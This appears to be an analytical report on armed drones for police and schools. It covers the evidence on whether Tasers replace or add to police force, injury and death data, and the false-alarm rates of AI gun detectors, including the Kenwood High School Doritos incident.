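Skydio's position has loosened. Asked in a June 2026 podcast interview about the belief that Skydio would not let the military arm its drones, its chief executive, Adam Bry, said he had "gotten some things wrong" in this area. He called it "ultimately misguided" for people in a Silicon Valley office to ban uses that seem bad to them, as quoted by EFF. EFF concludes that Skydio will not restrict what any of its customers do. That goes further than Bry's words, since he was talking about soldiers, but his reasoning seems to apply to police departments too.

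Bry defends police drones as narrow tools for emergencies, subject to public oversight. Jay Stanley of the ACLU disputes this and points to drones that patrol and monitor events, according to The Dispute Index's *Skydio CEO's police-drone claims challenged by ACLU's Jay Stanley* (2026). Bry has also explained how more reliable autonomous drones could let police expand their fleets without an operator for each one, according to Lawrence's *NRTCCA 2026 Quick Take* (2026). That may be reasonable for drones that carry only cameras. But if police later added Tasers, the fleet would already rely on operators who are away from the scene and each watching several drones, and following the board's rule would mean reorganising the whole programme.

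Ryan Calo, a law professor who resigned from the board, concluded that commercial interests can easily override ethics because ethics is not binding. He told The Markup that law "needs to be a backstop."

### The school drones against the board's list

The board's safeguards are a useful test of the drones now going into schools, because the board took the idea of an armed drone seriously and spent a year on it. However, the board did not write them for schools, and Campus Guardian Angel never agreed to them.

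| The board's safeguard | What is publicly known about the school drones | Status |
|---|---|---|
| No weapon designed to kill | They carry pepper gel, strobes and sirens; ramming could kill, but the company presents it as a way to stop an attacker | Met |
| A human decides on each use, with no standing instructions | Pilots control the flight and the weapons | Met, by the company's account |
| Try to calm the person first, unless the threat is imminent | Pilots talk to an armed person who is not shooting | Met, by the company's account |
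| Firing lock-out | A commander directs the pilots, but it is unclear whether anything blocks the weapon until a second person agrees | Unknown |
| Operators on the scene | The pilots are in Austin, Texas | Unmet |
| Direct line of sight, unless dangerous | Pilots see the person only through cameras | Unmet, unless the exception for danger applies |
| Approval by legislators | Florida and Georgia are funding trials; the Colorado academy is using its own money | Partly met in Florida and Georgia, unknown in Colorado |
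| A written policy that bans all other uses | The company reserves the drones for imminent threats to life, but it is unclear whether schools have binding policies | Unknown |
| High accuracy and protection against misfires and hacking | The company has published no hit rates from its most demanding trial | Unknown |
| Independent audit of aiming software | Pilots appear to aim without it | Not needed so far |
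| Training in flying, rules and calming people | Pilots come from drone racing and rehearse in a model of the school; their training in the rules on force is unclear | Partly met, otherwise unknown |
| Video and a public report after each use | Cameras send live video, but no drone has faced a real attacker, and it is unclear what the company would publish | Unknown |
| Performance data for researchers and the public | The company gives demonstrations and has applied for grants for a formal study | Unmet so far |
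| Power to disable a customer's device | The company's own pilots fly the drones, so it can refuse to | Met |

The school drones do best on having a human decide whether to use force, which the company advertises. Most of the unknowns are details an outsider would need to check the company's claims. A school district could resolve several of these unknowns before signing a contract by asking for the written rules on force and a promise to publish the video after any use.

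The requirement for operators on the scene is different, because the company could not meet it without giving up its main advantage. Its pilots can reach a corridor within seconds because they don't have to travel there. If every school needed an officer to fly the drones, it would be much harder to claim that the system is cheaper than a guard. The company could reasonably answer that its pilots, with the school's cameras and a colleague talking to the teachers, may know more than one officer at the end of a hallway. The board made the rule so that operators would be aware of the scene, and realistic drills could test whether the company's pilots are.

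A lock-out would also delay the pilot. Someone could die in the few seconds spent waiting for a supervisor while a gunman is firing, but the same delay might keep a pilot from mistakenly firing on a student who is standing still with something in his hand. The company could require a second person's approval in cases like the student's and let pilots act alone once someone has started shooting, although the pilot would then decide which case it is.

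The board liked the idea of selling the drones as a service because the seller could cut off a police department that misused the weapon. In the schools, however, the seller's own pilots operate the weapon, so somebody else has to stop them if they misuse it. A district could reserve the right to ground the drones at any time, but it would need its own access to the recordings to know when to do so.

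Nobody can yet fill in the row on performance data from real attacks, which are rare. Police use force far more often, and the board wanted Axon to collect data on how often officers with the drone used force. Members also wanted to know whether giving officers ordinary Tasers makes them use force more often. A research review that Axon agreed to fund found mixed evidence.

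## Whether less-lethal weapons replace guns or add to the force used

The best available evidence on whether police would use an armed drone instead of a gun or instead of talking comes from handheld Tasers. The review that Axon funded found only three studies that could isolate the effect of giving officers Tasers.

Ba and Grogger (2018), in *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Force*, explain why a new weapon can replace guns in some encounters and add to the force used in others. An officer who meets resistance weighs how long each option will take, how likely she is to be hurt, how badly the other person may be hurt, and whether she will be disciplined. A Taser may look better than a gun because it is less likely to kill, and better than wrestling because she can stay out of reach. It may also look better than talking because it is quicker. Some researchers call the habit of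 using a Taser instead of talking "lazy cop syndrome".

### Chicago, Las Vegas and London

Until March 2010, only sergeants and field training officers in Chicago carried Tasers. The police department then issued about 400 to patrol officers, aiming for one in every car. Ba and Grogger used reports of 36,112 incidents from 2005 to 2015 to compare changes in patrol officers' use of force with changes in sergeants' use of force.

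For the first two and a half years, the Tasers mostly added to the force used. Patrol officers used other kinds of force slightly less, but they used Tasers so much more that their total use of force rose by about 10%, though this estimate was only marginally significant. In late 2012 the department bought a new model and made officers recertify, using training materials that now covered health risks and officers' liability for excessive force. Ba and Grogger estimate that after this, having Tasers reduced patrol officers' total use of force by 14%.

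That reversal depends heavily on the comparison with sergeants. Patrol officers recorded 2.59 incidents per 100 officers a month before they got Tasers, 3.12 in the first period and 2.63 after the retraining, which is roughly where they started. The estimate shows a fall because sergeants' use of force kept rising, and the method assumes that patrol officers' use would otherwise have risen in parallel. The new Taser model arrived at the same time as the new training, so nobody can tell how much effect the training had.

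The study found no significant change in how often officers used their guns. The best estimate for the years after the retraining was a fall of about a third, but the 95% confidence interval implied by the published figures runs from a fall of more than three-quarters to a rise of about a fifth. The 733 firearm incidents in 11 years were too few to distinguish a large benefit from none. *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Firearms* (Ba and Grogger, 2019) re-examined the question and still found no decrease.

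The clearest evidence that Tasers replace guns comes from a training exercise in Las Vegas. Researchers randomly gave Tasers to 32 officers and left another 32 with their usual weapons, then put them all through staged confrontations. Ba and Grogger report that when the resistance was potentially deadly, 17 of the officers without Tasers used their guns, compared with 7 of the officers who had Tasers. Because the assignment was random, the Tasers probably caused the difference. But officers in a staged confrontation know they are not in real danger, so they may be more willing to try a Taser first than they would be on duty.

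In *The "Less-Than-Lethal Weapons Effect"*, Ariel, Lawes and colleagues (2019) studied police shifts in the City of London, the capital's business district. For a year from June 2016, they randomly assigned an officer with a Taser to 400 shifts and compared them with 400 shifts without Tasers. Police used force 23% more often overall on the Taser shifts. The rise was 48% among officers who carried Tasers and 19% among their colleagues who did not.

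Officers fired a Taser only twice during the study, according to the University of Cambridge, so nearly all the extra force must have taken other forms, such as restraint, handcuffing or irritant spray. Ariel thinks the sight of a weapon makes some people aggressive and that officers then respond more forcefully. The researchers cite as evidence a rise in assaults on officers from three to six. But with numbers that small, a split at least as uneven would occur about half the time even if Tasers made no difference.

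The experiment also randomised shifts but not officers. Friedman and colleagues repeat a warning from the Axon-funded review that more aggressive officers may have signed up for Taser training first. That could explain much of the 48%, and perhaps some of the 19% too, since an aggressive officer can draw partners into a struggle. Most British police don't carry guns, so the experiment could provide little evidence on whether Tasers replace shootings.

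Ariel advises keeping Tasers out of sight. A school drone that arrives with a siren and flashing strobes could hardly follow that advice, and if Ariel is right, some frightened teenagers will react badly to the drone.

### When police lose the Taser, or it fails

The best recent evidence that less-lethal weapons replace guns comes from places where courts restricted police use of Tasers. US appeals courts differ on when firing a Taser counts as excessive force, and sometimes change their position. Courtenay Monroe, Sophia Hatz and Kristine Eck compared police killings before and after such changes. Police shot and killed more people when courts became more restrictive, according to UC Merced's *Judicial Decisions on Electronic Control Devices and Police Escalation of Force* (2024).

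That result supports Rick Smith's belief that officers shoot less when they have an alternative, and it measures deaths on the street, which the Las Vegas exercise could not. But there are only about a dozen regional appeals courts, so the result must rest on few rulings, and other things may have changed in those states at the same time. Taking Tasers away may also have a different effect from introducing them, because an officer who has relied on one for ten years may have had little practice at anything gentler.

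Researchers who watch police at work see less-lethal weapons both replace guns and add to the force used. In *Technological innovation and police officers' understanding and use of force*, an ethnography of three departments, officers used Tasers in situations where they could have fired a gun, but some young officers also used them excessively.

A Taser can also fail, and the officer may then reach for a gun. The Trace reported two such cases in New York within three days. In the first, police killed a murder suspect who had reportedly threatened them with a knife. In the second, an officer on the subway shot a man accused of dodging his fare and threatening police with a knife, and also wounded a colleague and two bystanders. According to WCBE (2019), APM Reports examined fatal police shootings that followed failed Taser shots and found that in more than 100, the person had become more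 aggressive.

A Taser can fail because its two darts land too close together. The darts spread as they fly, and they usually have to land at least 12 inches apart to lock the muscles reliably. They need about 4 feet to spread that far on the Taser 7, and they needed 7 or 9 feet on Axon's earlier models. A drone pilot would therefore have to keep the drone far enough from a moving person for the darts to spread, but still within range. If the Taser failed, there would at least be no gun on the drone to use instead, although officers at the scene would have theirs.

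### How often people are hurt

Whether it matters that a weapon replaces talking depends on how much harm the weapon does. *Injury rates following conducted electrical weapons and other less-lethal force modalities* (Nielsen, Munkholm and colleagues, 2025) reviews 19 studies of real police encounters, mostly in the United States. The table gives the average share of cases in which the person was injured, weighted by the number of incidents in each study.

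| Force used | Injured, all studies | Injured, higher-quality studies |
|---|---|---|
| Pepper spray | 20.2% | 6.0% |
| Tasers and similar weapons | 24.5% | 26.8% |
| Baton | 30.4% | 40.7% |
| Police dog | 43.4% | 95.7% |
| Physical force | 59.4% | 31.4% |

Pepper spray has the best results in both columns, which favours the school drones' weapon over Axon's. In the higher-quality studies, Tasers do only slightly better than physical force, so a drone with a Taser would prevent few injuries to suspects if it replaced physical force. If it were used where officers would otherwise have talked, it would injure about one in four suspects, who would otherwise have been unhurt.

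Most of these injuries were minor, and police officers recorded most of them. Studies also differ on whether to count Taser dart punctures as injuries. According to Ba and Grogger, Kaminski and colleagues calculated an injury rate of 81% with punctures and 32% without them. The circumstances differ too, since police may send a dog after someone who is already violent and would have been hurt whatever force they used.

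Four studies in the review compared police departments before and after they got Tasers, or departments with and without them. Three found that injuries to suspects were 30% to 78% lower with Tasers. The fourth found that sudden deaths in custody were 6.4 times as common in the first year with Tasers. In Chicago, officers were hurt less often but suspects were not. A drone would also protect officers, but drone makers promise more than officer safety.

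### Deaths

Counts of deaths are even harder to interpret. *Why Did More Than 1,000 People Die After Police Subdued Them* (Dunklin, Foley and colleagues, 2024), an Associated Press investigation, identified 1,036 people who died between 2012 and 2021 after police used force that was not meant to kill. Medical officials said police had caused or contributed to about half of the deaths.

The count covers deaths involving Tasers, blows, physical holds and face-down restraint. Officers often combined several of these, so the count gives no death rate for any one weapon. It is also too low because many departments withheld records. *Key Findings From AP's Investigation Into Police Force* (Dunklin, 2024) reports that federal mortality data showed police involvement in at most 34% of the deaths.

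About 30% of those who died had been hurting or endangering others when police stepped in. Roughly 25% had threatened nobody or committed minor offences at most. In many cases in the second group, police could probably have kept talking or waited. The investigation could not count the people who are alive because an officer used a Taser instead of a gun.

Death counts for Tasers alone vary by source and date. Ba and Grogger cite a US government figure of more than 200 deaths after a shock. Friedman and colleagues cite Amnesty International's count of at least 500 in the United States between 2001 and early 2012, and PBS reported in a headline that police had killed more than 1,000 people with Tasers since 2000. A Taser shock does not always cause the death that follows it. Nielsen and colleagues describe two people who collapsed minutes after a shock and died, and in both cases the medical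 examiner ruled out the Taser as a contributing factor.

Serious harm from a single shock appears to be rare. *Removal of an Embedded Taser Probe in the Glans Penis*, a 2026 case report, cites estimates that 0.25% to 1% of cases lead to an emergency visit or a hospital stay. In *Distanzelektroimpulsgeräte (DEIG)*, a German review of the medical risks, Ackmann and Steven (2024) also judged the weapons' overall safety to be good and life-threatening effects to be rare.

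### Falls, long shocks and children

Some of the worst Taser injuries come from falls, because a person whose muscles have locked cannot put out his hands. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported that in 2016 Pennsylvania troopers chased Joshua Griffith, who had run from a traffic stop, and used Tasers on him twice. He hit his head on the pavement and became unresponsive after a struggle on the ground. His death is one of those in the AP's investigation. Dunklin and colleagues describe a Michigan teenager who was driving an all-terrain vehicle at speed and crashed when a trooper shocked him. A drone could shock people on stairs, rooftops and balconies where an officer would struggle to get within range.

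Darts can also hit the wrong part of the body. *Intracranial Penetrating Taser Dart Injury* (Riba, Samones and Dukes, 2025) describes the treatment of a man with a dart through the front of his skull. A drone hovering near a ceiling would fire downwards, so it might hit heads more often than an officer who aims at the back or the legs.

A Taser on a drone raises another problem, because a drone cannot handcuff anyone. A normal shock lasts five seconds, which gives officers time to take hold of the person. If officers have not arrived yet, the pilot has to let the person get up or give another shock. Kunz, Ho and colleagues expected that drones might need longer shocks. In *Electrical effect on probe wounds after long time exposure* (2025), they tested 20 to 30 seconds of current from a Taser 10 on 14 adult volunteers and found no electrical burns and no lasting discomfort.

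This result is reassuring about skin, which is what the study examined. The researchers placed the darts by hand on the lower body, recruited the volunteers at an Axon training course and gave each one $500 and a Taser. Six of the 14 volunteers stopped the current within 25 seconds. Someone who has been running, has taken cocaine or has a weak heart might respond very differently. Dunklin and colleagues also note that Taser's maker warns against repeated shocks.

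Children are largely missing from this research, although schools are the first buyers. The Chicago records left out juveniles, and the youngest volunteer in the Taser 10 study was 19. The youngest person in the AP's count of deaths was 15, but nobody knows how the risk for a 13-year-old compares with that for a grown man.

Little is known about chemical irritants in enclosed spaces either. *Health impacts of chemical irritants used for crowd control*, a systematic review of tear gas and pepper spray, could not estimate how often they injure people because nobody recorded how many had been exposed. It also found wide variation in the concentrations police used, and it describes its own count of deaths and injuries as likely a great underestimate. In a locked-down school, anyone who breathes the spray may be unable to leave, so figures from open streets could understate the risk.

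### Rubber bullets and flying drones

Impact projectiles cause the best-documented serious injuries. *Risks and regulation of rubber scattershot in Switzerland* (Fierz, 2024) found 36 known eye injuries from police rubber pellets there since 1980. The energy limits for these rounds were based on the assumption that an eye was safe if the pellet did not pierce it, but a pellet can cause permanent loss of sight without piercing the eye. *Kinetic Projectile Injuries Treated During Civil Protests in Los Angeles* (Pearl, Torbati and Geiderman, 2021) reports that one hospital there treated 14 people for projectile injuries in 48 hours of protests in 2020. The risk per shot cannot be calculated from these counts without knowing how many rounds police fired.

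Rubber bullets help to show the scale of a collision with a school drone. A moving object's energy is half its mass times the square of its speed, so each kilogram of drone flying at 60 mph carries about 360 joules. *Penetrating injury to the chest by an attenuated energy projectile* lists older rubber bullets that weighed 140 grams and flew at 73 metres per second, so each carried about 370 joules. Of 18 people those bullets hit in the chest, five had bruised lungs, two had broken ribs and one had a collapsed lung, but all 18 survived.

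A one-kilogram drone would therefore hit about as hard as one of those bullets. Its frame would spread the blow over a larger area and absorb some of it by breaking, but its propellers could cut, and a pilot chasing a running person might hit the face. Campus Guardian Angel could have a laboratory measure these effects on a crash-test dummy. The results would be far more useful to a school board than the comparison with a baseball bat.

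### Drones and robots that have already delivered gas

Police and soldiers have used less-lethal weapons from a distance for years, mostly against crowds. In 2018 Israeli forces dropped tear gas from drones on Palestinians protesting at the Gaza border fence. They used the drones alongside guns rather than in place of them. A United Nations commission of inquiry found that Israeli forces had killed more than 180 people at those protests with live ammunition by the end of the year. Some soldiers may still have held their fire because a drone had already scattered the crowd in front of them.

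In February 2024, police in the Indian state of Haryana dropped tear gas from drones on farmers who were trying to march to Delhi, and some farmers flew kites to bring the drones down. Police were also firing tear gas from the ground. The drones mainly let them gas people too far back in the crowd for an ordinary launcher to reach, some of whom might otherwise have escaped it.

In 2022, the Israeli army installed a remote-controlled device above a checkpoint in Hebron, in the occupied West Bank. It could fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. The army said it was testing the device for dispersing crowds and that the device would not fire live rounds. Soldiers who operate it remotely are safer from stones and have less reason to shoot in self-defence. To find out whether they shot less, researchers would need to compare injuries at that checkpoint before and after the installation,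 and with injuries at similar checkpoints without such a device.

Police stand-offs provide better evidence that less-lethal weapons replace guns. In 2014 police in Albuquerque, New Mexico, used a robot to release a chemical irritant in a motel room where an armed man had barricaded himself, and he surrendered. Without the robot, officers might have gone through the door and shot him, or been shot themselves. But they might also have waited him out or fired the gas through a window, and this one case can't show which of these the robot replaced.

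In Gaza and Haryana, the drones dispersed crowds, and most people in a crowd are in no danger of being shot. The Albuquerque robot was used against one armed man, and the Axon board limited its proposal to that kind of confrontation. The board also worried about wider uses, and the crowd-control drones are a reason to take that worry seriously.

### A trial that could settle it

Officers in the Chicago and London studies risked injury, and those in the Las Vegas exercise were rehearsing for encounters in which they would. In Chicago, officers were injured in 16.5% of incidents involving Tasers and 53.6% of those involving major force such as punches and kicks, which gave them a strong reason to choose the Taser. A pilot in another building faces no such risk, so the studies cannot show whether he would use force more or less often. His choice would depend more on time, the fear of discipline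 and any effect of distance on his judgement.

Drones would also create more opportunities to use force, because a drone can reach many more calls than an officer carrying a Taser can. Force could then be used less often per call but more often in total, so a trial has to measure both.

Police shootings are too rare for a simple trial to be practical. If officers used their guns as often as Chicago's patrol officers did before 2010, researchers would need about 8,000 officers with armed drones and 8,000 without, for a full year, to have an 80% chance of detecting even a halving of shootings. They could learn more by studying only calls about an armed person who has not yet attacked anyone. If police fired in 5% of those calls and the drone halved that rate, about 900 calls in each group would be enough.

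A trial should randomly assign each call to get no drone, a drone with only a camera and loudspeaker, or an armed drone. The unarmed drone is essential to the comparison because, if most of the benefit comes from seeing and talking, a city can get it without the Taser. In Chula Vista, for example, a camera alone was enough to show that a reported gun was a lighter. Researchers who do not work for the seller should record every shot, shock, threat and injury, including injuries to bystanders.

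They should also track the use of force across the whole department, in case officers begin sending the armed drone to shoplifters. The trial should last at least three years, because Chicago's results changed direction after two and a half.

School attacks are too rare for such a trial, but Florida and Georgia could still record why each drone was launched and what staff would have done without it. If most launches are for a pupil with a knife or for a mistaken report, the drones will mainly have replaced a teacher or school police officer who would have gone to look.

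## Whether a detector can tell who is a threat

How often an armed drone launches when there is no threat depends largely on what triggers it. At Deltona, a teacher triggers the drone with a button, whereas microphones and a human check trigger SoundThinking's unarmed campus drone. If armed drones were triggered the same way as SoundThinking's, a detector's mistake could send a weapon towards someone who had done nothing.

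### How cameras and microphones raise an alarm

Developers train a camera-based detector on many images of guns. The software examines video frame by frame and scores how closely each object resembles a gun. It flags any object that scores above a set threshold. A lower threshold would catch more guns but also flag more phones and umbrellas.

A single frame can be misleading, so a system may wait until it detects a weapon in several frames in a row. *Automatic Handgun Detection Alarm in Videos Using Deep Learning* (2017) measured how long a detector took to find a pistol in five successive frames. The detector failed in three of 30 scenes, even though the researchers had chosen scenes where a human viewer could see the pistol clearly. Detectors have improved since, but *Accurate and Efficient Two-Stage Gun Detection in Video* (2025) still lists small guns, poor footage, changing light and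 similar-looking objects as difficulties. Hands can also hide part of a gun, so *Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance* (2025) tries using the person's posture as well as the gun's appearance. In one example, the software mistook a student's book for a gun until the researchers gave it information about the student's posture.

ShotSpotter, the gunshot detection system that SoundThinking sells to cities, has more than 2,000 sensors in New York. It estimates where a bang came from by comparing when the sound reached different sensors. Software classifies the sound, and an employee then has about a minute to confirm or change the classification, using the recording, the shape of the sound wave and the number of sensors that picked it up. According to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*, reviewers dismiss most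 of these sounds, and police receive an alert only for the rest.

### A gun, an armed person and an attacker

A camera can show an object shaped like a gun. To conclude that someone is armed, a person or a program also has to know that the gun is real and who has it. To conclude that the armed person is about to hurt somebody, they have to know what that person intends. Only that last conclusion justifies force, and no sensor measures intent. A detector that flagged a plain-clothes deputy as a threat would be wrong even if it had correctly recognised the gun in the deputy's hand. Microphones reveal even less about people, because they register only that a shot has been fired and where.

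Posture can mislead a detector, even though it may seem to bring software closer to judging intentions. In December 2025 ZeroEyes, which sells AI gun detection to schools, alerted police to a man in camouflage at a middle school in Oviedo, Florida, who seemed to be holding a rifle at his shoulder. The school locked down, and an officer searched classrooms without finding him. Dispatchers looked at the image again and said the rifle might be a band instrument. The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025) reported that the officer found a student in the band room, dressed as a soldier for a themed dress-up day and holding a clarinet.

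ZeroEyes employs people with military or police experience to review each alert, and they had passed this one on. "We don't think we made an error, nor does the school," said Sam Alaimo, a co-founder of the company. He argued that it was better to send police than not to. That is a reasonable rule if an officer arrives, looks and leaves, although a lockdown frightens children and armed officers can make mistakes. It would be a bad rule for launching a drone with pepper gel, because the student was holding the clarinet much as a pilot would expect a gunman to hold a rifle.

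### What city auditors found

Audits of gunshot detection compare alerts with what police found when they arrived. In June 2023, New York police answered 940 ShotSpotter alerts. They confirmed 122 as shootings (13%), judged 47 unfounded (5%), and could not confirm the other 771 (82%). In the other months the auditors sampled, police confirmed between 8% and 20% of alerts.

An unconfirmed alert may still be a real shooting, because someone can fire a gun and leave no casing, victim or witness. The share of that June's alerts that were false alarms could therefore be anywhere from 5% to 87%. The police department objected that later evidence might confirm more shootings, but it did not collect the data to find out. ShotSpotter argued that the auditors had chosen the wrong metrics, according to Urgent Communications' *New York joins cities questioning ShotSpotter costs, benefits*.

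New York's contract required ShotSpotter to detect 90% of outdoor gunfire, but the score used to measure this did not account for false alerts. The score was the number of alerts sent divided by the sum of alerts sent and shootings missed, so an alert for a firecracker counted as a success. In Manhattan in February 2022, the company sent 105 alerts and missed 30 shootings, for a score of 78%. Another 165 alerts for firecrackers would have raised the score to 90%. In *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025), the comptroller's office complained that the contract gave the company a significant incentive to over-report.

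Chicago's inspector general counted just over 50,000 ShotSpotter alerts between January 2020 and May 2021. Police found evidence of a gun-related crime in about 4,500 of them, or 9%, PBS reported. SoundThinking replied in *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* that the inspector had examined how police used the tool rather than how well it worked, and had relied on incomplete data. Both points are fair, so ShotSpotter's true error rate is as uncertain in Chicago as in New York.

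Gunshot detection can still be useful when most alerts turn up nothing. New York officers reached the scene 98 seconds sooner on average after a ShotSpotter alert than after a 911 call about shots outdoors, which could help someone who is bleeding. In November 2026, Chicago voters overwhelmingly supported bringing the technology back, according to CBS News' *Chicago voters back return of gunshot detection technology*. But the alerts only direct police to a location, and an officer still has to find out whether anyone there is dangerous.

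### False alarms and missed guns in schools

The Washington Post also describes a ZeroEyes mistake from before the clarinet incident, a false alert in 2023 about a person with a rifle that locked down a high school in Clute, Texas. More recently, Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania switched off Wi-AI, a detector based on Wi-Fi signals, because it kept mistaking everyday items for guns. The school had agreed to help train the system, according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026), so its errors may be weak evidence of how finished products perform.

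Detectors also miss guns. Antioch High School in Nashville had Omnilert's gun detection software when a 17-year-old killed a classmate there in January 2025. He was reportedly too far from the cameras for the software to recognise his handgun. An injured student sued Omnilert in May 2026, alleging that it had not properly disclosed how distance, lighting and camera placement limit the system. No court has ruled on those claims. If a school relied on cameras alone to launch its drones, the drones would not launch after a miss like this.

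*Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) also mentions a district whose system identified six real firearms, and ZeroEyes says it has detected more than 1,000 weapons in three years. To judge those figures, a school board would need to know the number of false alarms as well. TechSpot reported that ZeroEyes has released little public data on accuracy or false alarms. No independent test of the main school systems appears to have come out in 2026. The most useful public figures come from a state investigation into a false alarm over a bag of crisps.

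### Kenwood High School, October 20, 2025

Four football players were waiting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, for a ride home after practice. Their coach had given them Doritos. At 7:04 p.m., Omnilert's software flagged an object in the hand of one player, 16-year-old Taki Allen. The software estimated a 90% probability that the object was a firearm, according to a lawsuit the students filed in November 2026.

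Omnilert's staff looked at the alert and forwarded it. Fifteen people received it, five in the school system and ten in the police department, according to The Banner. Two school safety officials and a police representative examined the images and cancelled the alert by 7:06. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) explains that these specialists decide whether to call the police, while other staff receive alerts only for information.

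The school's principal, one of those other staff, had opened the alert on her phone, followed a link to the video and enlarged the image. Investigators from Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education found that someone doing this could miss the text message announcing the cancellation. At 7:17, eleven minutes after the cancellation, she reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school. The lawsuit says she sent a screenshot. Because it was after school hours, that officer called the local precinct, and the first patrol officer arrived at 7:23 in response to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon". Omnilert had sent the image for review as a possible gun, but that description did not indicate that the weapon was unconfirmed.

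The lawsuit alleges that at least six police cars and eight officers came, several with guns drawn. It also alleges, as *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) reports, that the officers ordered all four boys to their knees, handcuffed and searched them, and found no weapon. In the suit's account, one officer remarked, "It's the Omnilert," and another thanked the boys for not running away, because "that would have been a real problem". Soon after the incident, Allen told The Banner that he had finished his snack and put the bag in his pocket minutes before the police arrived.

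Omnilert blamed the alert on the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image. The inspector general's office attributed it to the movement, position and angle of Allen's hand, and to reflections from what he was holding. In both explanations, the software responded to visual features unrelated to danger.

The school district said at the time that the system had worked as intended. The district's reviewers caught the error within two minutes, but that did not help Allen, because the police acted on a copy of an alert that was no longer valid. The inspector general's office recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, require staff to use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and hold training twice a year. The office could not verify that staff had received the original training, because nobody produced attendance records.

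The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, proposes on its *Omnilert* page that dispatchers check whether an alert is still active before sending officers. Dispatchers could do this only if they knew the call had started with software, so the group also wants police to be told when it has. The students are seeking damages and an order barring the county from using such detectors until it has better procedures. Omnilert said it was "truly sorry for the fear they and their families experienced", according to Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026).

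The district's staff cancelled the 7:04 alert, but if it had launched Campus Guardian Angel's armed drones, the pilot might have used force before they did so. The pilot would have had to notice the mistake alone, just after software had reported a gun. Chad Marlow of the ACLU expects reviewers in that position to err towards confirming the alert.

### Whether detectors make more mistakes about some people

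Allen and his friends are Black. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, doubts that the technology works fairly on Black people, especially those with dark skin, and also questions whether the principal would have reported white students. The inspector general's office concluded that Omnilert "did not show any bias", reasoning that the software analyzes only objects, not race or gender.

Software that never classifies anyone by race could still make more mistakes when dark hands hold dark objects in poor light. Comparing false-alarm rates between groups would show whether it does, but neither Omnilert nor ZeroEyes appears to have published such a comparison for race, age or disability. A child with a toy or a person leaning on a crutch might also set off more alarms than other people. An independent laboratory could test for these differences fairly cheaply by filming people of different ages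 and skin colours, with and without mobility aids, as they handled the same phones, tools and replica guns under the same lights.

### Why rare attacks make most alarms false

The base rate is how common real threats are among all the situations a detector watches. In schools it is extremely low, so even a very accurate detector would produce far more false alarms than real ones. The following example uses assumed figures:

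- A school has 200 cameras, and the detector watches them for 1,260 school hours a year.
- The detector raises one false alarm per 10,000 camera-hours.
- The country has 100,000 schools, and 30 of them have a shooting in a year.

Each school's cameras run for 200 × 1,260 = 252,000 camera-hours a year, which gives about 25 false alarms. Across 100,000 schools, that is 2.52 million false alarms a year, or 84,000 for each shooting. If human reviewers remove 99% of the false alarms, about 840 remain for each shooting. So even if the system detects every shooting, only about one in 840 alerts that pass review is for a real shooting.

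The figure of 30 shootings is realistic, since the Education Week count that Blad reported in May 2026 averages about 34 a year. The other inputs could be less accurate, so the table varies them one at a time.

| Assumption changed | False alarms per school per year, before review | False alarms per shooting, before review | False alarms per shooting, after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 84,000 | 840 |
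| 58 cameras instead of 200 | 7 | 24,000 | 240 |
| 60 shootings instead of 30 | 25 | 42,000 | 420 |
| One false alarm per million camera-hours | 0.25 | 840 | 8 |
| Reviewers remove 90%, not 99% | 25 | 84,000 | 8,400 |

The ratio is so large mainly because shootings are rare, which no buyer can change. Among the things a buyer can influence, the detector's false-alarm rate matters most. A school can count its cameras, but a guess about the false-alarm rate could easily be wrong by a factor of 100. *A Dataset and System for Real-Time Gun Detection in Surveillance Video* (2021) identified controlling false alarms as a major problem. A short demonstration can't establish the rate. For software that detects camera tampering, *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* (2026) calculated that nine camera-hours without a false alarm are still compatible with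 one every three hours.

The Baltimore County investigation offers a rough check on the example. The county has 165 schools and, by the inspector general's count, 9,500 cameras, or about 58 per school. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects its software flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts it forwarded required a call to the police. Staff have received thousands of alerts since 2023. Even if that means only 2,000 over two years, each school received about six a year, and the software must have flagged around 150 objects per school a year. If the cameras ran day and night, that is one flag per 3,400 camera-hours, three times the rate in the example.

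The example therefore probably overstates the software's accuracy, but it also understates how well reviewers screen out false alarms. In Baltimore County, two stages of review left fewer than one flag in 2,500 for the police. The lawsuit calls more than 99% of the forwarded alerts false positives. This overstates the evidence, because some of the alerts showed replica guns or objects that deserved a closer look.

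The calculation also counts only shootings, while a detector might find a student with a real gun who never meant to fire it. Schools would want to know about that student, but even if they are right to call the police, that does not justify having a drone spray him. The number of attacks is therefore the better comparison for decisions about force.

### When a teacher presses the button

If staff trigger the system with a panic button, the number of false alarms depends on how often they press it by mistake, not on the 252,000 camera-hours. A teacher presses the button because something has happened, and she may know that the boy in camouflage is in the school band. Campus Guardian Angel has published no figures on mistaken presses.

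If each school had one mistaken report of a gunman a year, there would still be about 3,300 mistaken reports for every real shooting. To match the 840 that remain after human review in the camera example, a school could have only one every four years. With 100 staff wearing buttons, each could make that mistake no more than about once in 400 years on average. This may well be achievable, since teachers rarely think they have seen a gunman. But a dropped tray can sound like a shot, students play pranks, and a frightened teacher may mistake a deputy running with a pistol for a gunman and press the button.

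Even after a correct press, the pilot at Deltona would still have to pick out the attacker in a school of 1,700 students.

Requiring two signals before launch, such as a camera alert and a button press, would sharply reduce false alarms if the two went wrong for unrelated reasons. A lockdown announcement would undermine that independence, because teachers who heard it might press their buttons without having seen anything.

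## Whether a remote operator really controls the decision

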